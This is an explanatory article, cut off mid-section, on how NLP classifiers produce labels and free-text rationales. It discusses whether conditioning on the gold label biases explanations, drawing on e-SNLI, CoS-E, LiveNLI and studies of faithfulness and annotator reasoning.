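# Predicting a label and explaining it together, and whether stating the correct label first biases the explanation

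## What is the difference between predicting, justifying and doing both at once?

A text classifier is a model that reads a passage and assigns it one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label a film review positive or negative, label a claim true or false, or choose the right answer to a question from five options. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also trained models to write a sentence or two explaining why the label is correct. These sentences are called free-text rationales or natural language explanations, and their main use is to help a person decide whether to rely on the label. A model can be given the label and write only the explanation, or it can produce both, in either order. The explanation may be identical in each case, but how much it reveals about the model depends a good deal on which method was used.

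The usual test is natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and chooses entailment if the premise guarantees the hypothesis, contradiction if it rules the hypothesis out, and neutral if it does neither. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human-written explanations to a Stanford collection of about 570,000 such pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a laughing child in a yellow safety swing with a dark-haired woman standing behind her, and the hypothesis is "A young mother is playing with her daughter in a swing." The label is neutral because the premise doesn't establish whether the two are related, and the explanation is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

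In this example, "neutral" is the label, the verdict the task requires. It is also the gold label, the one counted as correct in the dataset. A model given the same pair will output a predicted label, which may differ from the gold label. The sentence about children and daughters is the rationale, and the person who wrote it already knew the gold label.

Suppose a model outputs "neutral" and that same sentence as its explanation. Most readers would find the explanation convincing, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) mean by "plausible" in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation "faithful" if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and readers can't tell from the text whether this one does. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a network given only the hypothesis, without the premise, still labels 67% of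 the pairs correctly, because words such as "friends" and "old" appear mostly in neutral hypotheses. A model could predict "neutral" from a cue of that kind, never compare the child with the daughter, and still output the same explanation, which would correctly describe how the premise and hypothesis relate but not how the model chose its label.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves out some of the computation. Recent work such as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts both the distinction and the idea of degrees. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

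### The tasks as probability distributions

Here $x$ is the input (premise and hypothesis), $y$ is a label, $y^*$ is the gold label, $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label and $e$ is a rationale. A model that only predicts has to learn $p(y \mid x)$. A model that only justifies the gold label has to learn $p(e \mid x, y^*)$. A model that does both has to learn $p(y, e \mid x)$, the probability of each label and rationale together.

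*Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) studies justifying alone. Its model receives a picture, a question about it (why is one diner pointing at another?) and the correct answer (to tell the waitress who ordered the pancakes), and only has to write why that answer holds. The distribution $p(e \mid x, y^*)$ has no term for how the model would have answered by itself. The model may not have made any decision of its own, in which case the rationale has nothing to be faithful to.

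The joint distribution splits in two ways by the chain rule of probability. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, write out both. Label-first is

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\, p(e \mid x, y),$$

and explanation-first is

$$p(y, e \mid x) = p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, e).$$

Papers use different names for these tasks. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* (2023) uses "predictor" for $p(y \mid x)$ and "rationalizer" for $p(e \mid x, y)$. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses "rationalizing mode" when the explanation is conditioned on a label and "reasoning mode" when it is conditioned on the input alone.

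Both right-hand sides describe the same distribution, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model given the swing pair assigns probability 0.6 to entailment, 0.3 to neutral and 0.1 to contradiction. It would write the child-and-daughter sentence, $r$, with probability 0.8 after "neutral", 0.05 after "entailment" and 0.3 after "contradiction". If the label comes first, the probability of "neutral" together with $r$ is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If the explanation comes first, $r$ has a total probability of 0.24 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.30 over the three labels, and "neutral" follows it with probability 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, so the joint probability is again 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24.

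The equality concerns the whole distribution, though, and people usually want one answer from a model. Always taking the likeliest option breaks the tie between the two orders. A label-first model then prints "entailment", at 0.6. For the explanation-first model, suppose that the rationales in favour of entailment come in many different wordings, none with a probability above 0.2. Then $r$ is the likeliest single rationale, and "neutral" follows it. So one and the same joint distribution yields opposite labels, depending on which half comes out first. (Random sampling would give "neutral" 30% of the time in either order.)

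Trained models add a further gap, because they do not learn the same distribution from both directions. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a text's total probability is the same whatever order its words are predicted in. Luo and colleagues then trained 27 small GPT-2 models on neuroscience papers in forward, backward and scrambled order. Forward and backward models agreed closely, with correlations above 0.99, but the forward models consistently fitted the text slightly better, and their lead grew with model size. Models trained on scrambled text fitted it much worse. The study reordered single tokens, not a label and a rationale, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over. The general lesson does carry over, because the chain rule guarantees only what a model could represent, and training may not find it, as Bachmann and Nagarajan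 (2024) stress in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*.

A pipeline consists of two separately trained models, one that generates a rationale from the input and one that predicts the label from the rationale. In the version that Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith examine in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020), the second model receives only the rationale. The system therefore computes $p(e \mid x)\, p(y \mid e)$, which departs from the chain rule by replacing $p(y \mid x, e)$ with $p(y \mid e)$. This is harmless only if the rationale carries everything in the input that matters for the label, and often it doesn't. Camburu and colleagues give the example of the rationale "A woman is a person". If the premise says that a woman is in the park, this rationale supports entailment when the hypothesis is that a person is there, but contradiction when the hypothesis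 is that no person is there. On one set of commonsense questions, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a model given only human rationales chose the right answer 68.63% of the time, compared with 80.84% for a model that was also given the question.

A pipeline is attractive because the label comes from the rationale, which is all the labelling model sees. Wiegreffe and colleagues doubt that this does much to explain the decision. A model can hardly write reasons for a label without some idea of which label it is supporting, so the model that writes the rationale has to choose one implicitly, without labels to learn from, and that choice is left unexplained.

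### What a label-first model learns, and what it does at test time

Most joint models, also called self-rationalizing models, learn by teacher forcing. At each position in the training text, the model receives the correct preceding words, even where it would have written different ones, and training raises the probability of the next correct word. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) presents WT5, a label-first model that outputs a label, the marker "explanation:" and then the rationale as one string. For the swing pair, the target is "neutral", followed by the marker and the child-and-daughter sentence.

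Treat the label as a single token and leave out the marker, which is the same every time. The target is then $y^*$ followed by the rationale tokens $e^*_1, \dots, e^*_m$, and the loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities at each position:

$$L = -\log p(y^* \mid x) - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(e^*_j \mid x, y^*, e^*_1, \dots, e^*_{j-1}).$$

By the chain rule the sum over the rationale tokens collapses into one term:

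$$L = -\log p(y^* \mid x) - \log p(e^* \mid x, y^*).$$

A model that only justifies takes $x$ and the correct label $y^*$ as input, and its loss covers only the rationale tokens, as in the work of Marasović and colleagues. That loss, $-\log p(e^* \mid x, y^*)$, is exactly the explanation term in the loss of a joint model that states the label first. With a model such as GPT-2, which reads prompt and answer as one continuous text, the two training strings can even be identical, and the only difference is whether the label token counts towards the loss. A label-first joint model therefore also learns every rationale with the correct label already in its context.

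Models that share the same explanation term can still differ, because in the joint model the label term acts on the same parameters. The balance between the two terms matters because a rationale has many words and a label has one. If the model gives "neutral" a probability of 0.3, the label term is about 1.2. If it gives each of the eleven words of the rationale a probability of 0.5, the explanation term is about 7.6. Camburu and colleagues corrected for this with a weight $\alpha$, training on $\alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$. The label's position may also matter. *Dual Teachers* argues that in models with a separate encoder for the input, moving the label from the output to the input lets the encoder relate it more richly to the premise and hypothesis.

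The two models differ at test time. The justify-only model still receives the gold label $y^*$, if it is available, while the joint model must predict a label $\hat{y}$ and then write its rationale from $p(e \mid x, \hat{y})$. Camburu and colleagues place the gold label before the explanation during training and the classifier's own prediction there during testing. This mismatch is generally called exposure bias, and the usual concern, as in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025), is that one wrong token leads to more. Here, a single wrong label token is enough to affect the whole rationale, since every word depends on it.

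Training pairs each input with its gold label, so the training data has no rationale for calling a neutral pair an entailment. When the model does print "entailment" for the swing pair, it generates the explanation by extrapolating from pairs that really were entailments. The explanation may well be fluent, but the model hasn't been trained to write that the label it just printed looks wrong.

Explanation-first models also have a mismatch between training and testing. Their loss is $-\log p(e^* \mid x) - \log p(y^* \mid x, e^*)$, so no label precedes the rationale, but the labelling step is trained with human rationales and must use the model's own at test time. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of the human rationales in e-SNLI have label leakage, meaning that they reveal the label to a reader who has not seen the input. This makes labelling very easy during training, because the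 model can infer the label from the rationale alone.

| Arrangement | Rationale depends on, in training | Rationale depends on, at test | Label depends on, at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justify only | input and gold label | input and gold label | no label produced |
| Label-first joint model | input and gold label | input and predicted label | input |
| Explanation-first joint model | input | input | input and generated rationale |
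| Pipeline | input | input | generated rationale |

### When the gold label and the prediction differ

The invented model from earlier gives entailment 0.6, neutral 0.3 and contradiction 0.1. If it picks its most likely label, it outputs "entailment" and might then write that a woman standing behind a child's swing is a mother playing with her daughter. That is bad reasoning, but it addresses the label the model chose. If the same model is given the gold label, neutral, it will probably write that "child" does not imply "daughter". This is a better interpretation of the two sentences but a misleading account of the model, which gave entailment twice the probability of neutral. Anyone who took the explanation at face value would think the model had drawn this distinction when predicting the label, and it had not.

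Scoring explanations by their word overlap with a human reference can make this worse. Hase and colleagues point out that when the gold label is A and the model predicts B, an explanation for A scores higher than one for B. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want gold labels kept out of faithfulness evaluation entirely. A wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one, and probably more when someone is looking for errors.

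When a model predicts the wrong label, a rationale conditioned on the gold label supports a decision the model did not make. This happens in 16 cases out of 100 for a model that is right 84% of the time, roughly the accuracy of the label-first model in the e-SNLI paper.

In the other 84, the predicted and gold labels are the same, so a given model will produce the same distribution of rationales whichever one it is conditioned on. These cases avoid the mismatch, but the rationale may still misrepresent how the model reached the label. The model outputs the same token, "neutral", whether it compared the woman with the mother, noticed a word that is common in neutral hypotheses, or was right by luck. When a label-first model generates the rationale, it may have access to internal traces of how it chose the label. But the loss rewards it for matching a human sentence, and no term compares that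 sentence with the model's computation.

### Three worries that often travel together

A post-hoc rationalization is a set of reasons written for a conclusion that was already decided. People who call an explanation a post-hoc rationalization can be making different complaints, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

One complaint about prompting with the gold label is that the rationale explains the wrong decision. This can happen only when the gold label differs from the label the model would have given, which is easy to check by running the model without the gold label and comparing the two. It is also easy to fix by putting the model's own prediction in the prompt instead.

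The rationale may also be a template that the label triggers. In the extreme case, $p(e \mid x, y)$ reduces to $p(e \mid y)$ with a few words copied from the input. Human annotators also use templates, and Camburu and colleagues had to filter out explanations of the form "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair. *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision* (2020) reports that models produced mostly trivial rationales when justifying a judgement after the fact, on a task about how new information strengthens or weakens an inference.

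Teacher forcing, which shows a model the earlier parts of the correct answer during training, may encourage the habit. Bachmann and Nagarajan show on a path-finding puzzle that a model trained this way can learn to exploit the revealed part without learning to plan the path. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer. A model could exploit a revealed label in the same way, though their experiments did not involve rationales. Templates also distort simulatability, a popular measure of explanation quality based on how much a rationale helps an observer predict the model's output. If a model uses a stock phrase for neutral pairs, the observer can name the label every time without learning anything about the pair.

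The hardest complaint to test is that a rationale can be convincing, address the right decision and be specific to the input, yet not describe what caused the label. Narang and colleagues concede that WT5 could generate a reasonable-sounding explanation with no such connection to its label. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, as Wiegreffe and colleagues point out, a large enough model could learn to label and to imitate human rationales equally well without the two skills sharing any information inside it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that human judgement measures plausibility, so asking people to rate the explanations won't help.

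This complaint is also separate from the one about templates, because a template explanation can be fairly close to the model's actual reason. For example, a model might label a pair neutral because the hypothesis contains the word "old", then write its stock explanation that no one's age was mentioned.

The order of the label and the rationale does not determine whether the rationale reflects what produced the label. In a label-first output, the rationale cannot have caused the label, but it can still describe accurately what did. In an explanation-first output, the rationale could influence the label, but Sun notes that a coherent chain of reasoning may still rationalize an answer instead of reflecting what produced it. Telling these cases apart requires an intervention, such as changing the stated label, the rationale or the input and checking what else in the output changes.

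## Did the people who wrote the training explanations already know the answer?

Models learn to write explanations from human examples. In e-SNLI and CoS-E, two of the most popular collections of free-text explanations, annotators saw the correct label before writing, so their explanations are also gold-conditioned. In a few smaller collections, each person chooses a label and then explains that choice, which gives some idea of what the usual method leaves out.

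### How workers wrote the e-SNLI and CoS-E explanations

For e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the gold label, highlighted the words that seemed essential for that label, then wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words.

The label determined which words a worker could highlight. Workers had to highlight at least one word from the premise for entailment pairs and at least one from each sentence for contradiction pairs, and they could highlight words only from the hypothesis for neutral pairs. In the swing example, a worker could mark "mother" and "daughter" but not "woman" or "child". Camburu and colleagues thought these rules helped put workers in the right frame of mind. The rules also meant that the gold label influenced the explanation before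 the worker started writing it.

Many workers relied on templates, such as "[entire premise] implies [entire hypothesis]" for entailment and "It can either be [entire premise] or [entire hypothesis]" for contradiction. Camburu and colleagues listed these templates, searched the dataset for close matches and had workers redo the matching explanations, 11% of the total. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and estimated the final error rate at 9.62%. Entailment had by far the highest error rate, 19.55%, partly because the hypothesis often just repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain.

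Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) note in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 explanation datasets, that even after the clean-up, later work by Camburu's group found 28 templates tied to particular labels, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment. The group called the templates a natural consequence of the task, so knowing the label may not be what causes them.

CoS-E covers CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed each worker a question, the answer choices and the correct answer, and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" (The "predicted output" was the correct answer.) One worker per question highlighted the relevant words in the question and wrote an explanation of at least four words.

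The correct answer appears in 58% of the explanations. Some workers explained it by ruling out the other choices, and Rajani and colleagues take this as a sign that even people find many of the questions hard to reason about. Quality control was looser than for e-SNLI. In version 1.11, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 different questions, and Wiegreffe and Marasović suspect that a single worker entered it each time.

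### How much the explanations give away

Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the explanation, not the premise or hypothesis, and it predicted the correct label 96.83% of the time. This is consistent with the 97% leakage estimate from Hase and colleagues, who used a different model. They also estimated about 85% for CoS-E, where Rajani and colleagues got 84.5% from a model that saw the explanation and the answer choices but not the question.

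People did much worse than the model on CoS-E. Rajani and colleagues asked crowd workers to pick the answer from the explanation and the choices, and the workers picked the intended answer only 52% of the time. The model had trained on thousands of these explanations and could have picked up the habits of the people who wrote them, while the crowd workers had no such training. A leakage rate therefore depends on the reader as well as the text.

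Hase and colleagues stress that leakage isn't a fault in itself. In one e-SNLI pair, the premise has an adult holding a stick and the hypothesis has an adult walking away empty-handed. The explanation is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Anyone can tell from this that the label is contradiction, but it is still a good explanation because it names the fact that makes the label correct. By contrast, for a CoS-E question about when people buy more products, the correct answer is "economic boom" and the human explanation is "being able to use", which neither leaks nor explains the answer.

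Some of the leakage is also by design. Camburu and colleagues asked for explanations that make sense without the two sentences, and preferred "Anyone can knit, not just women" to "It cannot be inferred they are women". Leakage doesn't prove that the writer was told the label, because someone who chose "contradiction" unprompted would probably reveal it just as readily. The evidence that these datasets are gold-conditioned comes from how workers wrote the explanations. Leakage rates only measure how much of the label ended up in the text.

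The writers' knowledge of the answer becomes a problem when people use the explanations as if they had been written without it. Rajani and colleagues found that a model given the human explanations at test time answered 89.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.8% for a model without explanations. They call this an "unfair setting" because the person who wrote the explanation had seen the answer. Leakage of the label can also distort judgements of quality. When Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the label.

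### When people explain their own choice

*Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) instead uses explanations written by the people who chose the labels, which it calls "ecologically valid". An earlier version of the paper, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (2023), argues that explaining only the official label may not reflect how annotators make decisions.

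The LiveNLI dataset has 1,415 explanations for 122 natural language inference items, with at least ten annotators per item. Earlier annotators had disagreed on most of the items but were unanimous on 12, and the LiveNLI annotators disagreed even on these. In one of them, the premise is that the original wax models of some river gods are on display in a museum, and the hypothesis is that thousands of people come to see them. All five of the original annotators had called this neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral got 73% of the weight and entailment 23%, and one annotator who chose entailment argued that museums generally draw a lot of visitors. If annotators had been asked only why the pair was neutral, the dataset would not include this reasonable argument.

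LiveNLI's explanations are also longer than those in e-SNLI, averaging 28.7 tokens against 13.3, and more varied in vocabulary. These differences can't all be attributed to letting people choose their own labels, because LiveNLI also uses harder and more varied sentences than e-SNLI, whose premises are all photo captions, and its instructions told annotators to avoid phrases like "Just because X doesn't mean Y". A fair test would have some people explain a label they had chosen and others explain the same label after being told it, with the same items and instructions for both groups.

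Collecting the label and explanation together ensures that the label is the writer's own, but not that the explanation accurately describes how they chose it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labelling, describes explanations collected this way as capturing reasoning at the time of labelling and not "retrospective rationalization", which seems too strong. In *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, Tan (2021) cites classic psychological research by Nisbett and Wilson suggesting that people's reports of their own mental processes can be highly inaccurate. In admissions decisions, for example, people can cite legitimate reasons for a preference that is really about race. Tan, who also worked on LiveNLI, adds that people can write explanations for incorrect labels. An annotator may well settle on "neutral" by feel and look for a reason afterwards.

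Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, checked whether people stand by such explanations. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence explaining each label they chose, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same four saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They accepted 88.57% of their own explanations and rejected or were unsure about the rest.

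In one item, the premise is that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator had called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. On rereading, that annotator rejected the explanation, although two of the three colleagues accepted it. The pair is better read as neutral, because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. The annotators had read each other's reasons by then, so the second judgement measures what people will defend after seeing the alternatives, not how they first decided.

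### When several labels are defensible

Some disagreement is error, but much of it remains after annotators review their labels. The VariErr items had an average of 1.76 different labels each before the second round. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed every label that none of the annotators who chose it still supported, the average was 1.50. These items came from a pool with known disagreement, so the figure for ordinary items should be lower.

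The same thing happens with the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026) asked five new annotators to label and explain each of 225 pairs whose original label was neutral. All five agreed on 105 pairs, and on 31 the majority chose entailment. This shows that e-SNLI workers sometimes had to defend a label that most people in another group would have rejected. But 31 in 225 isn't an estimate for neutral pairs in general, because Riedler and colleagues picked the pairs partly by how their labels changed when a photo replaced the caption.

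Wiegreffe and Marasović write that asking someone to explain an assigned label assumes that the person finds it correct or at least likely. Someone who doesn't can offer "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They advise collecting the label and the explanation from the same person, or at least asking whether the explainer agrees with the label. Hase and colleagues give a rough idea of how often explainers might doubt the label. When three of them answered items from the two datasets by hand, they matched the official label only 70% of the time on the inference pairs and 72% on the commonsense questions. However, they hadn't chosen the sample to be representative, and they saw only part of the material for some items.

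People who agree on a label can still give different reasons for it. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as pointing out that something isn't mentioned or drawing on knowledge of the world. Among 1,002 e-SNLI items with three explanations each, 61.2% had more than one kind of reasoning for the same gold label. In one LiveNLI item, for example, a speaker is sick of winter and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators chose contradiction, one because the speaker was complaining about winter, not summer, and the other because someone who hates winter for its dead plants probably loves summer.

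The same person can also give the same label for different reasons. Riedler and colleagues had the same annotators judge each hypothesis twice, first against a caption and then against the photo it described. They compared 850 pairs of explanations from items where the pattern of disagreement had changed, and in 157 pairs the annotator kept the label but gave a different reason.

Annotators less often give the same reason for different labels. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the eight categories to LiveNLI and VariErr and found that two annotators who used the same kind of reasoning usually chose the same label, while two who chose the same label often reasoned differently. One exception is an item about whether an author's hunches were unrealistic, which the text doesn't say. One annotator chose neutral because the text doesn't say, and another chose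 contradiction for the same reason. So the label is easier to predict from the reason than the reason is from the label, but neither determines the other. Most of e-SNLI nevertheless has one label and one explanation per pair, because Camburu and colleagues collected three explanations only for the validation and test pairs.

### Taking the label out of the prompt

An explanation-first model sees no label before it writes its rationale, but the gold label may still influence it through the training explanations. Rajani and colleagues trained such a model on explanations by workers who had seen the correct answer. They describe the model's own explanations as not conditioned on that answer, which is true of the prompt, since it contained only the question, the choices and the words "commonsense says".

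A little notation makes the point more exact. Let $h(e \mid x, y)$ be the distribution of explanations that people write for input $x$ when told that its label is $y$. Every training explanation in e-SNLI and CoS-E comes from $h(e \mid x, y^*)$. An explanation-first model has to predict this text from $x$ alone, and the best it can do on a new input is

$$p(e \mid x) = \sum_y p(y^* = y \mid x)\, h(e \mid x, y),$$

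where $p(y^* = y \mid x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the official label, given the input. The label has gone from the prompt, but it is still in the formula. In effect, the model has to guess which label the dataset would give and write what a person would write after being told that label. A justify-only model learns the same $h$ and is spared the guess.

Now suppose that people explain labels they chose themselves. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the share of people who choose $y$, and $g(e \mid x, y)$ the distribution of explanations they write for it. The training text then follows

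$$p(e \mid x) = \sum_y q(y \mid x)\, g(e \mid x, y).$$

The weights now reflect how people's judgements divide among the labels rather than how likely each label is to be the official one. In one LiveNLI item, the question is whether a television commentator has a large following among pundits because of a stance on air strikes, and the labels split 0.4 for entailment, 0.3 for neutral and 0.3 for contradiction. A dataset with a single gold label would have explanations for only one of these, leaving at least 60% of the judgements unexplained.

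Gold-conditioned training text also gives a model few examples of weighing one label against another. In the museum example, one LiveNLI annotator chose both entailment and contradiction, and explained that a museum needs thousands of visitors to stay open, unless it is a big one with better things to see than the wax models. A worker assigned a single label to defend has little reason to write an explanation like that. LiveNLI, VariErr and the pairs from Riedler and colleagues, which would supply such examples, still total fewer than 850 items, while e-SNLI has about 570,000.

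## Is it easier to justify a given label than to predict one and justify it?

A model that receives the gold label doesn't have to work out which label its explanation should support, so its task should be easier. In the most direct test, receiving the label gave one of two models a large advantage, but most of the successful explanations were stock phrases. Something other than the missing label also seems to have held back the models that had to predict and explain together. Later work with larger models gives better evidence that a model can explain answers it can't find by itself.

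### A direct comparison

Brahman, Shwartz and colleagues compared justifying a given label with predicting and justifying one in *Learning to Rationalize for Nonmonotonic Reasoning with Distant Supervision*. Their task is defeasible inference, in which new information makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, a bird probably flies, but learning that it is a penguin makes that less likely. Each item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, and a third sentence called the update. The update is labeled a "strengthener" if it makes the hypothesis more likely and a "weakener" if it makes it less likely. If the hypothesis is that some people are in a work meeting, an update placing them in a conference room is a strengthener. The rationale has to explain why the label applies.

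Nobody had written rationales for this task, so Brahman and colleagues gathered them automatically. They had GPT-2 complete phrases such as "The definition of ... is" for important words in each item. They took likely causes and effects from COMeT, a model of everyday if-then knowledge. They also added the update to the premise and collected explanations from a copy of WT5, the label-first model trained on e-SNLI.

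Most of these candidates were poor, so Brahman and colleagues ranked them with a classifier trained on e-SNLI. The classifier took an item and a candidate rationale as input and predicted entailment or contradiction. The researchers counted strengtheners as entailment and weakeners as contradiction, then kept the 10% of rationales for which the classifier's confidence in the correct label was highest. This left about eight rationales per item and more than 730,000 training examples.

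In the justify-only set-up, the model receives the premise, hypothesis, update and label, and writes the rationale. In the joint set-up, it receives everything but the label, and writes the label and then the rationale, so it is a label-first model. In a second joint set-up, the model is given the label and invents the update before explaining it, which is a rather different problem. Brahman and colleagues trained both GPT2-XL, which reads everything as one continuous text, and BART-L, which has a separate encoder for the input, in each way.

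Three crowd workers judged each rationale, and the majority decided. The reported counts imply 200 strengtheners and 200 weakeners per model. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for strengtheners, then the percentage for weakeners.

| Model and set-up | Relevant | Factually correct | Explanatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-L, label given | 80.0 / 80.5 | 55.0 / 58.0 | 47.0 / 33.0 |
| BART-L, label predicted | 26.0 / 18.5 | 35.5 / 30.5 | 7.0 / 1.0 |
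| GPT2-XL, label given | 33.5 / 60.0 | 52.5 / 45.5 | 2.0 / 4.5 |
| GPT2-XL, label predicted | 27.0 / 39.0 | 36.5 / 29.0 | 8.5 / 3.0 |

The joint models' explanatory scores ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, including the set-up with invented updates. Brahman and colleagues conclude that justifying a known label is easier, and that the joint task is more realistic. But only BART-L showed this advantage in explanatory rationales. GPT2-XL did badly either way, and on strengtheners it did slightly better without the label.

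### What the successful rationales looked like

Brahman and colleagues then read the 160 BART-L rationales that workers had accepted as explanatory, 94 for strengtheners and 66 for weakeners. All but about six fitted one of a few templates. For strengtheners, 65% had the form "[update] implies [hypothesis]", sometimes reversed, and another 15% called one a rephrasing of the other. For weakeners, about two-thirds said that something cannot be both what the update describes and what the hypothesis describes. A model given the label can choose the right template without using the meaning of the sentences.

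A model given the label still has to fill the template sensibly, and BART-L often failed to. In one item, the premise has two men in orange uniforms working in front of a train, the hypothesis is "Tall humans working", and the strengthener is that the men can easily touch the top of the train. The strengthener matters because it suggests that the men are tall, but BART-L wrote that touching the top of the train implies that they are working. The label was enough for the model to select "implies", but it attached the wrong part of the hypothesis.

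The weakener templates are too strong even when the model fills them correctly. A weakener only has to make the hypothesis less likely, but "something cannot be both" implies that it is impossible. This logic comes from contradiction in e-SNLI and doesn't quite fit this task. Workers who marked such a rationale as explanatory were probably crediting it for arguing against the hypothesis.

### Did the missing label cause the gap?

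Brahman and colleagues suggest that the joint set-up makes trivial shortcuts harder to learn, but it is hard to see why it would. The joint model writes its label first, so in training it can learn that "implies" follows "strengthener", just as the justify-only model can. The two models differ only at test time, when the joint model's own label may be wrong.

Wrong labels alone can't account for a gap this large, though. Suppose joint BART-L explained as well as the justify-only version whenever its label was right, and workers rejected every rationale for a wrong label. Even if it had chosen labels at random, workers would have accepted about 23% of its strengthener rationales and 16% of its weakener rationales, but they accepted only 7% and 1%. For wrong labels alone to produce those figures, the model would have had to label only 15% of strengtheners and 3% of weakeners correctly. A model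 that favours one label could do that badly on one type of item, but not on both.

The relevance scores suggest another cause: joint BART-L apparently had trouble writing about the item at all. Relevance fell from about 80% when the label was given to 26% for strengtheners and 18.5% for weakeners when the model had to predict it. Both versions of BART-L saw the same three sentences, and the missing label was a choice between two options. Even a rationale for the wrong label would still be about those sentences.

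The training data may be part of the reason. Workers judged a sample of the automatically collected rationales and found only 9% of those for strengtheners and 12% of those for weakeners explanatory. Joint BART-L's rationales were about as bad as the ones it was trained on, while the justify-only version's were much better. The BLEU scores, which here measure word overlap with the noisy rationales, fit this reading. The joint version scored 24.5 and the justify-only version 13.2, so the version people preferred resembled its training data less.

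About 7% of the training rationales came from the copy of WT5, and workers found more than 60% of the sampled rationales of that kind explanatory. Justify-only BART-L seems to have adopted this style and joint BART-L seems not to have, but the experiment doesn't establish why. BART-L may make better use of a label in its encoder than of one it has just generated. GPT2-XL has no separate encoder, and its training loss covered the whole text, including the input, so its joint and justify-only training were nearly the same. That would explain why being given the label didn't improve its explanations, but its scores are too close to zero to confirm this or rule it out.

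The filter might also explain the justify-only model's success, since it favoured rationales that helped a classifier recover the label. Brahman and colleagues retrained the model without the filter, and the explanatory scores were 49% for strengtheners, much as before, and 26% for weakeners, somewhat worse. With only the WT5-style rationales, the scores were 50.5% and 29%. The filter therefore doesn't account for the model's success. Neither check covered the joint model, where it would have been more informative. A cleaner comparison would train both versions on the better rationales, report how often the joint model predicts the right label, and score those items separately.

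### When the label made almost no difference

Rajani and colleagues tried something similar a year earlier and found no such gap. Their model described above wrote its explanation without seeing the answer, which they call "reasoning". They also trained a second version with the correct answer in the prompt, which they call "rationalization".

The two versions often wrote identical explanations, or ones that differed only in word order or in which answer choice they mentioned. For example, one question was where someone getting ready for a long hike put the food, and the answer was a backpack. Without the answer, the model wrote "a backpack is a place to store food and supplies", and with it, "a backpack is used to carry food and supplies". Sometimes giving the model the answer seemed to make the explanation worse. For a question about what feeling people get from knitting, the version without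 the answer wrote that knitting is "the only thing that is relaxing", while the version with it repeated most of the question.

Rajani and colleagues also asked crowd workers to guess the answer from the explanation alone, and the workers succeeded 42% of the time with either version. The test isn't very sensitive, because guessing among three choices would give 33% and the human explanations only reached 52%. It also measures how clearly an explanation points to an answer, not how good the explanation is. Still, a large benefit from knowing the answer should have shown up somewhere, and the explanations written without it were more useful to a second model answering the questions. They improved on the previous best accuracy by about 10 points, compared with 6 for the rationalizations.

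The kind of label may partly explain the contrast with defeasible inference. "Strengthener" applies to thousands of items, so a model can learn one phrase that suits them all, whereas "backpack" is the answer to very few questions and has no stock phrase. The prompt also lists the answer choices, so a model that hasn't been told the answer can still write about the right one if it guesses correctly. However, the two studies differ in the model, the task and the source of the explanations. Also, neither version in Rajani and colleagues' experiment is a joint model, since a separate model chose the answer.

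### Prompting a large model with the right answer

Larger models could generate explanations without being trained on thousands of them. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 8 to 24 worked examples, each with a question, its gold answer and an explanation. The prompt ended with a new question, its gold answer and the word "why?".

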